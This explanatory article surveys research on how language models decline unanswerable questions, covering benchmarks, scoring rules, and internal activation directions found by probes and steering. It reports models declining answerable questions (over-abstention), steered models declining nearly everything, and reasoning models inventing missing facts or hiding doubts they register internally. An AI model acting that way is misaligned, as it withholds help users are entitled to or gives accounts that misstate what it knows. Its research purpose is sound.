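# Internal directions that control when language models abstain, and models built to be interpretable

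## What are unanswerable questions, and what is a direction inside a model?

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chatbots are language models that companies have trained further to reply to questions and requests. Models can't reliably answer some questions, because the facts they need are missing or the question itself rests on a mistake, but they often answer confidently anyway. Researchers have therefore searched the numbers a model computes while processing a question for a pattern that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones and controls whether the model declines to answer. Other researchers are trying to build models whose inner workings people can read from the start. Both groups use the idea that a concept can correspond to a direction in the space of the numbers a model computes.

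### Kinds of unanswerable question

An unanswerable question, in the sense used here, is one for which the model has no sufficient basis for a reliable answer. Six kinds come up repeatedly in the research:

- Evidence missing from a passage. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, give a passage that places Norman architecture before Early Gothic, with the question "What architecture type came after Early Gothic?"
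- False premise. "In which year did Napoleon win the Battle of Waterloo?"
- Unsolvable problem. "A train leaves at nine and travels at 80 kilometres an hour. When does it arrive?" Nobody can work this out without the distance.
- Invented entity. "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" The title is fictional, and the question comes from Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*.
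- Ambiguous wording. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is another of their examples. More than one film has that name, and putting "2006" before "film" repairs the question.
- No agreed answer. "Is there life on other planets?"

These kinds overlap. The train problem, for instance, is also a case of missing evidence. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) group such questions a little differently, with separate categories for subjective questions and for questions whose answer has changed since the model's training. They acknowledge that their categories also overlap and don't cover every case.

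A question can also be unanswerable for some models but not others. Nobody can say when Napoleon won at Waterloo, but one model may have learned the answer to a question about an obscure village while another has not. Researchers can use invented entities to stand in for real ones that are unfamiliar to a model, since they can be sure the model never learned about the invented ones. *PhantomBench* (2026), a large test made of questions about non-existent concepts, offers evidence that a model's behaviour on these concepts reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones.

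### Abstention, over-abstention and safety refusal

Abstention means declining to answer because there is not enough basis for an answer. Besides a plain "I don't know", Kirichenko and colleagues count replies that express uncertainty, point out what is wrong with the question, or answer only part of it. Over-abstention means declining a question the model could have answered.

Safety refusal is different from abstention, although the two can look the same from outside. A model that declines to write a tutorial on picking the lock of somebody's front door may have all the information it needs, but it declines because answering would be harmful. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction. Usage varies, however, and Itai and colleagues call both "abstention".

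Counting abstentions on unanswerable questions is not enough to tell whether a model abstains well. Suppose that somebody tests three models on 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, with these invented results:

| Model | Declines, of 100 unanswerable | Declines, of 100 answerable |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 5 |
| B | 95 | 70 |
| C | 100 | 100 |

The abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. C scores highest, at 100%, but it is useless because it declines every question. The over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions that a model declines, and it is 5% for A, 70% for B and 100% for C. This rate is not enough on its own either, because a model that never declines anything gets the best possible score, 0%. A good model declines a much larger share of unanswerable questions than of answerable ones, as A does.

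Some researchers report precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were warranted, instead of the over-abstention rate. A's precision is 80 out of 85, or 94%. But precision depends on the mix of questions. If only 10 of every 110 questions were unanswerable, A would decline about 8 of those and 5 of the answerable ones, and its precision would drop to about 62%, even though the model and its two rates had not changed.

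### How well models abstain

The broadest test so far is AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta. They kept 17 of 82 shortlisted datasets and made three more from well-known mathematics and science tests by deleting everything in each problem except the final question. The 20 datasets contain about 35,000 prompts. They mix answerable and unanswerable questions so that, as *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) explains, a model cannot score well by declining everything. Another language model judges whether each reply counts as an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample, which is good enough for averages, but small differences could be due to judging errors.

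Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models. Abstention rates ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made almost no difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as with 405 billion.

The finding that drew the most attention concerns reasoning models, which are further trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models from which their developers had made them, so the architecture and earlier training were the same. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training raises accuracy. They often made up the missing information. Raising one model's reasoning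 budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of problems and got worse on another. The reasoning frequently contained expressions of doubt that did not appear in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) goes further and argues that reasoning models internally recognize that a problem is unsolvable but do not state this in their answers.

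Part of the explanation is probably how developers score models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) points out that most benchmarks reward guessing over abstention. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An attempt that succeeds with probability p then scores 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining scores higher whenever p is below one half. They used a refined version of this scheme to train an 8-billion-parameter model that beat three much larger commercial models on questions with no known answer.

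The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. The newest paired measurement for the models of late 2026 comes from Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. With the help of language models, they wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers on the Arctic, always including the option "I abstain from answering". Each question has a version that lists the correct answer and a second version that replaces it with a wrong one, leaving abstention as the only correct choice. Eight models answered every version three times.

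| Model | Abstains, correct answer listed | Abstains, correct answer removed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 |
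| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 |

Removing the right answer raised the rate at which models declined to answer by an average of 5 points. This effect varied very little between models, although they differ greatly in how often they decline overall. Only the rises for Astra and Fable 5.1 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The test measures knowledge of Arctic science as well as abstention. A model that never learned a finding has no basis for choosing the right option when it is listed, or for detecting that it has been removed. Declining in the first case is arguably sensible, so some of Astra's 63% is over-abstention only by the scoring rules. When Astra did pick an answer, it was right 54% of the time, more often than any of the other models. No Arctic scientist checked the questions.

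Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers still newer models but tests something narrower. All of its questions have answers, which a model may or may not have learned. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. This tiny model can hardly owe its rank to wide knowledge, but a model can achieve a low rate just by declining often. Newer models do not always do better. The news site The Decoder reported that, on an earlier version of the test, Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

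### Activations and the residual stream

All of these tests evaluate a model from the outside. To understand what a direction inside the model means, we need a rough picture of how the model computes.

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B, the small model that Itai and colleagues mainly studied, has 36 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. A 50-token question therefore produces 36 × 50 = 1,800 activations before the model starts its answer.

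Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the rest comes from a feed-forward network (usually called the MLP), which works on each position separately. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to this stream, an early layer's contribution remains available to later layers unless a later update cancels it out.

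Studies of abstention mostly use activations from the end of the prompt. In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the last position can draw on the entire question, and the model computes the first token of its reply from there. Lim and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, and Lavi and colleagues use the formatting tokens right after the user's text for the same reason.

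### Directions and projections

An activation of 2,560 numbers is a point in a space with 2,560 dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space. The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation extends along that direction. It is the dot product of the activation and the direction scaled to length 1, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products.

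Take a two-dimensional example in which the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The activation (3, 1) has a projection of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and the activation (1, −2) has a projection of 1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −1. If the direction stood for unanswerability, the first activation would come from a question the model represents as unanswerable, and the second from one it represents as answerable. Lavi and colleagues found that the scale of real projections varies across models and datasets, so a researcher has to choose a threshold above which a question counts as unanswerable.

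Researchers usually compare two directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors after scaling each to length 1. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

Itai and colleagues build on the linear representation hypothesis, which gives a reason to expect a direction for a property like unanswerability. It holds that models encode many concepts as directions in activation space, with a larger projection where the concept is more strongly present. Lavi and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this for sentiment, truthfulness and safety refusal. It remains a hypothesis, and it may not apply to every concept. A direction need not line up with any single one of the 2,560 numbers, so researchers have to search for it, usually by comparing average activations on two sets of questions.

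### Probes and steering

There are two ways to test a candidate direction, and they support different conclusions. The first is to predict a property from the model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that does this. For comparison, Lavi and colleagues use a logistic regression probe to predict whether a question is unanswerable. Projecting an activation onto the direction and applying a threshold also gives a prediction. If the predictions are accurate on new questions, the activations contain information about whether a question is unanswerable, and that information can be read out.

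That does not mean the model uses it. The unanswerable questions in a dataset may be longer than the answerable ones, and the probe may have picked up length. Or the activations may carry the information, but nothing later in the computation depends on it.

Steering tests this by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. In the example above, adding twice the direction to (1, −2) gives (2.2, −0.4), which changes the projection from −1 to 1 and leaves everything perpendicular to the direction the same. If the model now declines questions that it used to answer, then changing the activations along that direction changes its behaviour. However, a large enough change in any direction will disrupt a model, and strong steering can make its output repetitive. Lim and colleagues and Itai and colleagues therefore also steer with random vectors,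 to check that the effect is specific to the direction they found. Even if random vectors don't have the same effect, steering shows only that the direction can influence abstention, not that the model relies on it when nobody intervenes.

Probes and steering are tools of post-hoc interpretability, the attempt to explain a model after developers have trained it only for prediction. Developers can instead make a model interpretable by design, so that the parts used in an explanation are also parts of the computation that produces the output.

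## How is an unanswerability direction found and tested?

Early evidence that language models register unanswerable questions came from models that usually answered them anyway. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, gave three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters a passage and a question, and the passage sometimes lacked the answer. They used three datasets that later studies have also relied on:

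- SQuAD 2.0 has questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, including unanswerable ones that look plausible.
- Natural Questions has real queries to Google's search engine. For the unanswerable cases, Slobodkin and colleagues paired a query with a similar paragraph from the same article that annotators had not marked as the answer.
- MuSiQue has questions that take several steps, each of which needs a different paragraph. Swapping out one of those paragraphs makes the question unanswerable.

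They scored the models by F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is high only when both precision and recall are high. Recall here is the abstention rate. With an ordinary prompt and no examples, the models' F1 ranged from 5.7% to 46.3%. A prompt that mentioned that a question might have no answer raised F1 a great deal, in one case from 5.7% to 85.6%.

A jump that large suggests that the models already had the relevant information but weren't using it. To test this, Slobodkin and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on the last layer's activation at the first token of each reply, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions per dataset. With the ordinary prompt, the probes reached an F1 of 75.5% to 90.4%, far above that of the models' own replies. Adding the hint barely changed the probes' scores in eight of nine cases, although it changed the replies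 much more.

For comparison, the same kind of probe scored between 15% and 48% on the model's initial token vectors, before any layer has brought in context. This baseline is easy to beat, because a classifier can get a high F1 score by flagging many questions as unanswerable. Given the mix of questions in the test sets, flagging every question would score about 67% on SQuAD, 82% on Natural Questions and 57% on MuSiQue. The main probes beat all of these figures, but on Natural Questions only by 4 to 6 points.

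Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether a model uses this information. They removed from its activations everything a linear classifier could use to tell answerable from unanswerable questions, while changing the activations as little as possible. In the 20-billion-parameter model Flan-UL2, this lowered abstention F1 on SQuAD from 50.1% to 31.2%. The result suggests that the information helps cause abstention, but it covers one model and one dataset. The share of answerable questions answered with exactly the right words also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the removal did some unrelated damage.

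### Difference in means

Work by Lavi and colleagues, first released in September 2025 and presented at the EACL conference in March 2026, replaces the trained probe with a simpler calculation. They put each passage and question into a prompt that tells the model to check whether the passage contains the answer and to reply "unanswerable" if it does not. They then record the activation h at every layer ℓ and at each position p among the formatting tokens after the user's text. For each combination of layer and position they calculate a candidate direction:

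v(ℓ, p) = average of h(ℓ, p) over unanswerable examples − average of h(ℓ, p) over answerable examples

This is the difference in means. Averaging over hundreds of examples reduces the effect of details in particular passages, and subtracting removes what the two classes have in common. The result is the average shift from answerable to unanswerable questions.

The calculation does not isolate the part of that shift related to answerability, so the direction, like a probe, may partly reflect question length. Matched question pairs reduce this problem, and Itai and colleagues found that directions from such pairs steer models more strongly than directions from separately collected questions.

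### Choosing one candidate by its effect

A model with 32 layers and five recorded positions yields 160 candidate directions. Lavi and colleagues choose the one that does most to make the model abstain, rather than the one that best separates the two classes. On a separate validation set, they add each candidate to the activations at its own layer and position, then measure the probability that the model's reply begins with the token "un". They use this probability as a stand-in for abstention because "unanswerable" begins with that token in both of their models.

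If pᵢ is that probability for validation example i, and there are K examples, then the steering score of a candidate is

ψ = (1/K) × Σᵢ [log pᵢ − log(1 − pᵢ)]

The term 1 − pᵢ is the total probability of all other tokens, so each bracket is the log-odds of "un". It is 0 when the model gives "un" a probability of one half, about 2.2 at a probability of 0.9 and about −2.2 at 0.1. The method selects the candidate with the highest average. In Llama-3-8B the selected candidate came from layer 16 of 32 for every dataset, and in Gemma-3-12B it came from layer 26 or 27 of 48.

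The sum covers both answerable and unanswerable examples, so a candidate scores higher for pushing the model towards "unanswerable" on any question, even one that the passage answers. This matters for the steering results below.

Selecting a direction by its effect can give a different result from selecting one by its accuracy. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, trained two probes in each of seven models working on mathematics problems. One predicted whether the problem was solvable, and the other whether the model would treat it as solvable in its written reasoning. The cosine similarity between the two probe directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, so they were related but clearly distinct. A criterion based on the model's next word may favour a direction for declining to answer over one for recognizing that an answer is missing. However,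 Lavi and colleagues drew all their candidates from the contrast between answerable and unanswerable questions, and used the steering score only to choose among them.

### From a projection to a prediction

To classify a new question, they scale the chosen direction v to length 1, which gives v̂, and project the question's activation onto it:

φ = h · v̂

If φ is above a threshold τ, the question counts as unanswerable.

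Suppose activations had only two dimensions. The answerable examples average (1, 0) and the unanswerable ones (3, 1).

1. The difference in means is (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (2, 1).
2. Its length is √5, or about 2.24, so v̂ is about (0.894, 0.447).
3. The answerable average has a score of 1 × 0.894 + 0 × 0.447 ≈ 0.89. The unanswerable average has a score of 3 × 0.894 + 1 × 0.447 ≈ 3.13.
4. A threshold halfway between them would be about 2.01.
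5. A new activation of (2.5, 0.5) scores about 2.46, which is above the threshold, so the classifier flags the question as unanswerable.

The midpoint is only for illustration. Lavi and colleagues set τ with an ROC curve, which plots the share of unanswerable questions caught against the share of answerable questions wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. They choose the point closest to the ideal corner, where the classifier catches every unanswerable question and has no false alarms. A threshold that catches 80% with 15% false alarms is √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25 away from that corner. One that catches 90% with 30% false alarms is about 0.32 away, so they would choose the first.

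In the same example, steering by adding 2v̂ to any activation raises its score, the projection onto v̂, by exactly 2, because v̂ · v̂ = 1. The answerable average moves from 0.89 to 2.89 and the unanswerable average from 3.13 to 5.13. Both are now above the threshold, and the gap between them is still 2.24.

### Accuracy on the dataset that supplied the direction

Lavi and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B trained to follow instructions. They added RepLiQA to the three datasets above. People wrote RepLiQA's documents specially for it, and the documents do not appear on the web, so a model cannot answer from memory. The researchers drew 4,000 examples, half of them unanswerable, from each dataset. They used 1,200 to calculate the directions, 800 to choose the direction and threshold, and 2,000 for testing.

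They mainly compare their method with a logistic regression classifier like the one Slobodkin and colleagues used, trained on the same 2,000 non-test examples. The table gives macro-average F1, the average of the F1 scores for unanswerable and answerable questions. Flagging every question as unanswerable would score only 33%.

| Dataset | Llama, direction | Llama, classifier | Gemma, direction | Gemma, classifier |
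|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.7% | 83.6% | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| RepLiQA | 96.4% | 98.1% | 89.0% | 98.0% |
| Natural Questions | 78.6% | 81.4% | 80.6% | 83.2% |
| MuSiQue | 77.1% | 83.0% | 75.9% | 83.8% |

The logistic regression classifier scores higher than the difference in means in every row, usually by a few points. This is expected, since logistic regression adjusts every weight to separate the training classes, while the difference in means is a single subtraction. Combining two directions from different layers and positions raised average F1 by less than one point.

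The projection and the model's replies differed most on RepLiQA. Llama declined only 41.9% of the unanswerable questions, even when the prompt told it to reply "unanswerable" if necessary, while the projection flagged 96.1% of them. In Gemma, however, counting the model's abstentions gave a slightly higher F1 than the direction on Natural Questions (80.8%) and a clearly higher one on MuSiQue (79.2%).

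### Transfer to other datasets

A direction that captures unanswerability in general should also work on datasets that weren't used to find it. When Lavi and colleagues moved from the original dataset to the other three, recall on unanswerable questions dropped by an average of 30.2 points for the classifier but only 7.4 for the direction.

These two numbers make the direction look better than it is, because recall ignores false alarms. In Llama, the direction from SQuAD caught 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions, but it also flagged 83.6% of the answerable ones. The threshold was simply too low for the new dataset. In the other direction it was too high, and the MuSiQue direction caught only 18.5% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD. Macro-average F1 counts both kinds of error. Averaging the scores that Lavi and colleagues published for the twelve transfers in each model gives a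 smaller advantage:

| Average macro F1 on unfamiliar datasets | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 65.9% | 68.6% |
| Direction, original threshold | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Direction, recalibrated threshold | 81.8% | 79.2% |

For the last row, they kept each direction but chose a new threshold using the new dataset's 800 validation examples. Average F1 came within 2.6 points of the scores for directions derived from the new dataset itself. This suggests that the original directions already ranked the questions fairly well and that the threshold was the main problem. The result for the Natural Questions direction on MuSiQue in Llama is uncertain, because the main figure gives a recalibrated F1 of 77.1% but the scores in an appendix table average about 58%.

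With recalibration, the direction significantly outperformed the classifier in 11 of 12 transfers in Llama and 10 of 12 in Gemma. Without recalibration, it did so in 7 of 12 in each model. The recalibrated comparison is uneven because it uses labelled examples from the new dataset to adjust the direction but not the classifier's threshold. The classifier might have improved just as much if its threshold had also been adjusted.

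The earlier classifier's poor transfer was probably partly a threshold problem too, since more recent results show that trained probes can also rank questions from an unfamiliar dataset well. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression probes on six newer models with roughly 8 to 31 billion parameters. Probes trained on SQuAD and tested on MuSiQue, or the reverse, reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unanswerable question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, and it does not depend on a threshold.

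Kamiński and colleagues also ruled out differences in vocabulary as the explanation for the probes' success on their version of MuSiQue. This dataset uses each question twice, once with the paragraph needed to answer it and once with a similar paragraph in its place. A classifier given only word frequencies scored 0.48 on it, no better than guessing.

### Questions that come without a passage

All four datasets concern missing evidence in a passage. Lavi and colleagues also applied their directions to two datasets of a different kind, SelfAware and CREPE. SelfAware mixes ordinary factual questions with questions that have no agreed answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" CREPE contains questions from an online forum, some of which rest on a false premise. With the original thresholds, F1 was below 57% on SelfAware and no higher than 46% on CREPE. After recalibration, it rose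 to 71.3%–78.7% on SelfAware but only 59.1%–61.9% on CREPE.

The SelfAware result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the dataset takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and the two sets differ in topic and vocabulary. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) found that a classifier given only the words of each question could separate the two sets with an AUROC of 0.87. Lavi and colleagues derived their directions from other datasets, so the directions could not have picked up SelfAware's wording, but with a new threshold they may partly be separating factual questions from philosophical ones.

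CREPE is a cleaner test, since both kinds of question come from the same Reddit forum and Wagner got an AUROC of only 0.59 from the words alone. In five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, a difference-in-means direction computed on CREPE itself reached 0.74 to 0.78. That was better than a trained logistic probe (0.69 to 0.73) or asking the model whether the question's premise was sound (at most 0.67). The activations therefore contain information about false premises, but much less than about missing evidence, and a direction found on passages picks up only part of the information about false premises.

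The difference in means beats a trained probe on CREPE but loses to one on the passage datasets. A likely reason is the amount of data. A logistic probe has thousands of weights, one for each number in the activation, so with only a few hundred examples it can fit accidental patterns. The difference in means is much less prone to this.

### A closer look at the errors

Some of the direction's apparent errors are errors in the datasets. Lavi and colleagues manually reviewed 100 misclassified examples, 50 from SQuAD and 50 from Natural Questions, each set split evenly between answerable and unanswerable questions.

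| Cause of the error | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| The direction was wrong | 34 | 19 |
| The dataset's label was wrong | 8 | 18 |
| The answer was present but not clearly tied to the question | 3 | 9 |
| The question had a grammatical problem | 2 | 4 |
| The passage made no sense without its title | 3 | 0 |

Wrong labels were most common among the unanswerable cases in Natural Questions, where they accounted for 11 of 25 errors. For example, the dataset labels a question about where the ileum is located in the body as unanswerable, but the passage describes the ileum as the final part of the small intestine. Automatically pairing a question with a similar paragraph can produce wrong labels because the new paragraph may contain the answer.

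These counts suggest that the direction is somewhat better than its Natural Questions scores indicate. They can't be used to calculate a corrected score, because the review covered only errors. Nobody has counted the cases where the direction agreed with a wrong label and was scored as correct.

### Searching for a ready-made feature

The difference in means and the trained probe both start from labelled questions. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is a network that learns without labels to express activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. If one of those features tracked answerability in every setting, that would be good evidence that the model represents answerability as a single concept.

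Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, searched Google's Gemma 2 for individual features whose strength predicted whether a question was answerable. They used 2,000 SQuAD examples and existing autoencoders with about 131,000 features at each of two layers. At the later layer, the best feature was right on about 80% of new SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for a linear probe on the residual stream.

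They then tested the features and the probe on four other datasets. Two were also based on passages, and they made the other two. One of these contained equations in which a needed variable was sometimes undefined, and the other contained questions about the ages of people who were either famous actors or had randomly generated names. Neither the features nor the probe transferred consistently. Several features and the probe did well on the equations, but the features did badly on a set of yes/no questions and the probe did badly on the questions about ages. The probe's results on unfamiliar datasets also varied a lot depending on which SQuAD examples it was trained on.

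When Heindrich and colleagues searched for features on each dataset separately, they always found one with more than 80% accuracy. These were generally not the features they had found using SQuAD. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single feature.

Heindrich and colleagues tested transfer to tasks less like their training data than Lavi and colleagues did, which partly explains why the results differ. Recognizing an undefined variable or an unknown actor is very different from noticing that a passage lacks information, and the strongest transfers of Lavi and colleagues' difference-in-means directions were between passage-based tasks. Heindrich and colleagues also kept the thresholds they had fitted on the training data, so some of their failures may be of the kind that recalibration largely fixed for Lavi and colleagues.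 They studied only one model family, because the autoencoders they tried for a Llama model had no usable answerability feature, and they did not test the effect of adding a feature to the activations.

### Adding and subtracting the direction

Up to this point the evidence concerns detection. To see whether the direction affects behaviour, Lavi and colleagues added α × v̂ to the activation at the selected layer and position, with α ranging from −2 to 2, and had another model judge whether each reply was an abstention. These are the averages over both models and all four datasets at the two extremes:

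| Steering strength α | Declines, unanswerable | Declines, answerable |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |

With the same prompt but no steering, the models declined about 64% of unanswerable test questions on average. Moving the activation along the direction therefore strongly increases or decreases abstention. Lavi and colleagues do not report a comparison with random vectors, but Itai and colleagues compared their own abstention directions with random vectors and found that the random vectors had no effect.

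At +2, however, the models decline almost every question, whether or not the passage answers it, and the abstention rates for answerable and unanswerable questions differ by only 1.6 points. The steered models behave much like the invented model C in the previous section, which declined everything. The direction controls how readily a model declines, but adding it does not make the model better at telling which questions to decline.

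The worked example shows why, since both groups move towards abstention together and the gap between them stays the same. The steering score also encourages this because it rewards a push towards "unanswerable" on every question. A selective intervention would have to depend on the question. The projection could be used for this, because it separates the two classes reasonably well before anything is added.

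The α values +2 and −2 are hard to interpret on their own. Llama's classification thresholds lay between −0.40 and 0.79, so adding 2 takes a typical score well past all of them, and the test measures the effect of a very strong push. Gemma's thresholds lay between about 14,000 and 40,000, where adding 2 should change almost nothing, so for Gemma α presumably multiplied something much longer than a vector of length 1. Lim and colleagues set the strength relative to the typical length of an activation at the given layer, which makes the numbers comparable across models.

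Subtracting the direction did not remove abstention completely. At −2, the models still declined 19.4% of unanswerable questions, about ten times the rate for answerable ones. For some of these questions, the score may have been too high for the subtraction to cancel. The decision to abstain may also depend on more than this one direction. The intervention changed only one position at one layer, and later layers could still use attention to bring in information from the passage and the question.

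## Do all kinds of declining share one direction?

Lavi and colleagues extracted their directions from passages with missing answers, and those directions detected false premises only weakly. A model may therefore have a different direction for each reason to decline. In 2026 several groups tested this by extracting and comparing directions for other reasons, such as unsolvable mathematics, invented entities and harm. The directions differ but overlap, and adding almost any of them makes a model decline more often. How much they overlap is much less certain. Published cosine similarities between the abstention and safety-refusal directions range from about 0 to nearly 0.8, and some of the conflicting figures are for the same model.

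### What a cosine means

Most of these comparisons use cosine similarity. For a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1, it equals the dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

The cosine also determines how much steering along a changes the projection onto b as a side effect. Moving an activation 2 units along a raises that projection by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If b were (0, 1), the cosine would be 0, and the same move would leave the projection unchanged.

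A small cosine can still be meaningful in a space with thousands of dimensions. Itai and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, the cosine between a random vector and an abstention direction is typically within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.19 is therefore much larger than chance would produce, even though moving the activation 10 units along one direction moves it only 1.9 units along the other. But beating chance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism for declining. Activations from real text vary much more along some directions than others, so two directions may overlap for reasons unrelated to declining.

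### Missing evidence, unsolvable problems and false premises

In November 2026 Lim and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions from 500 questions in each of three datasets. SQuAD 2.0 covers missing evidence. UMWP contains mathematical word problems, some unsolvable, and FalseQA contains questions with false premises. The main tests used Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3, in versions with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

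The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, so the directions partly overlap, and steering with different ones can produce different replies. In one example, Llama was given a passage about a computer network that installed a fast link in 1999 and was asked what the network installed that year. With the SQuAD direction added, the reply was that the text had no information about this. With the mathematics direction, the reply was that the question was too vague. With the false-premise direction, the reply was that this might be a trick question about a network that did not exist. All three replies were wrong, and each gave the kind of reason that would suit the dataset behind its direction.

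To find what the directions have in common, Lim and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into perpendicular components. For three directions it works like this:

1. Scale each direction to length 1, so that none counts for more just because it is longer. Call them d₁, d₂ and d₃.
2. Stack them as the rows of a matrix.
3. Find the vector v of length 1 that makes (d₁ · v)² + (d₂ · v)² + (d₃ · v)² as large as possible. This is the leading component.
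4. Divide that sum by 3, its largest possible value, to get the component's share.

The leading component's share ranged from 0.55 to 0.67 across models. Two further components, perpendicular to v and to each other, made up the rest.

More than half may sound like good evidence of a common mechanism, but the method returns a leading component for any three vectors, however unrelated, and its share can't fall below one third. If every pair of directions has the same cosine c, and c is not negative, the share is (1 + 2c)/3:

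| Cosine between each pair | Share of the leading component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Shares of 0.55 to 0.67 correspond to cosines of about 0.33 to 0.50, so they mostly restate the pairwise cosines.

Each direction was also closer to the leading component, with cosines of 0.60 to 0.88, than to the other two directions. This is partly arithmetic too, because the leading component was almost identical to the average of the three directions, and even three perpendicular directions would each have a cosine of 0.58 with their average. Geometry alone therefore can't show that the component has anything to do with abstention. Lim and colleagues make the same point about their method and test the component by steering with it.

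### Steering with the common component

This test used answerable questions on which the unsteered model did not abstain, so the starting abstention rate was zero. Adding the common component raised it to between 78% and 100%, depending on the model and dataset. Adding a random vector of the same length raised it to at most 13%. The test used only one random vector per model, but the gap is very large.

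The effect carried over to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions not used to find the direction, where the models abstained on 88–93% of questions. The component also raised abstention to 88–98% on subjective questions, ambiguous questions and questions about recent or fast-changing facts.

All the TriviaQA questions have answers, so those abstentions were all unwarranted. As with Lavi and colleagues' direction, steering did not make the models more selective. With the component added, the models even abstained on 64% to 90% of conversational openers, compared with 8% to 14% without it. Llama had given a friendly reply to "Hey man, what's up?" but now responded that there was no earlier conversation or context. The component may represent a general tendency to withhold an answer, rather than anything specific to unanswerable questions.

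The abstention rates also combine two kinds of reply. In a full abstention, the model gives no answer. In a partial abstention, it expresses doubt or rejects the question's premise but still gives an answer. These are the rates on answerable questions from the three original datasets, with the component added:

| Model | Full abstention | Partial abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 97% | 1% |
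| Gemma 3 | 83% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5 | 28% | 60% |

Almost all of Qwen3.5's partial abstentions (173 of 180) rejected the question's premise. For instance, one TriviaQA question asked who famously had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra, but the steered Qwen3.5 said that no one had and that the question rested on a false premise. A judge that checks only for signs of abstention would count this confident false statement as a success.

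Subtracting the component had the opposite effect. On unanswerable questions that the models had declined, it cut the abstention rate from 100% to between 7% and 22%, averaged over the datasets, in the three main models and two older ones. The random vector also lowered the rate, to between 58% and 82%. Every question in this test began as an abstention, so any disturbance could only reduce the rate, and the effect of the direction is the difference between the two results. That difference is large, but it shrinks if only full abstentions count.

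### Pairs of questions that differ in one place

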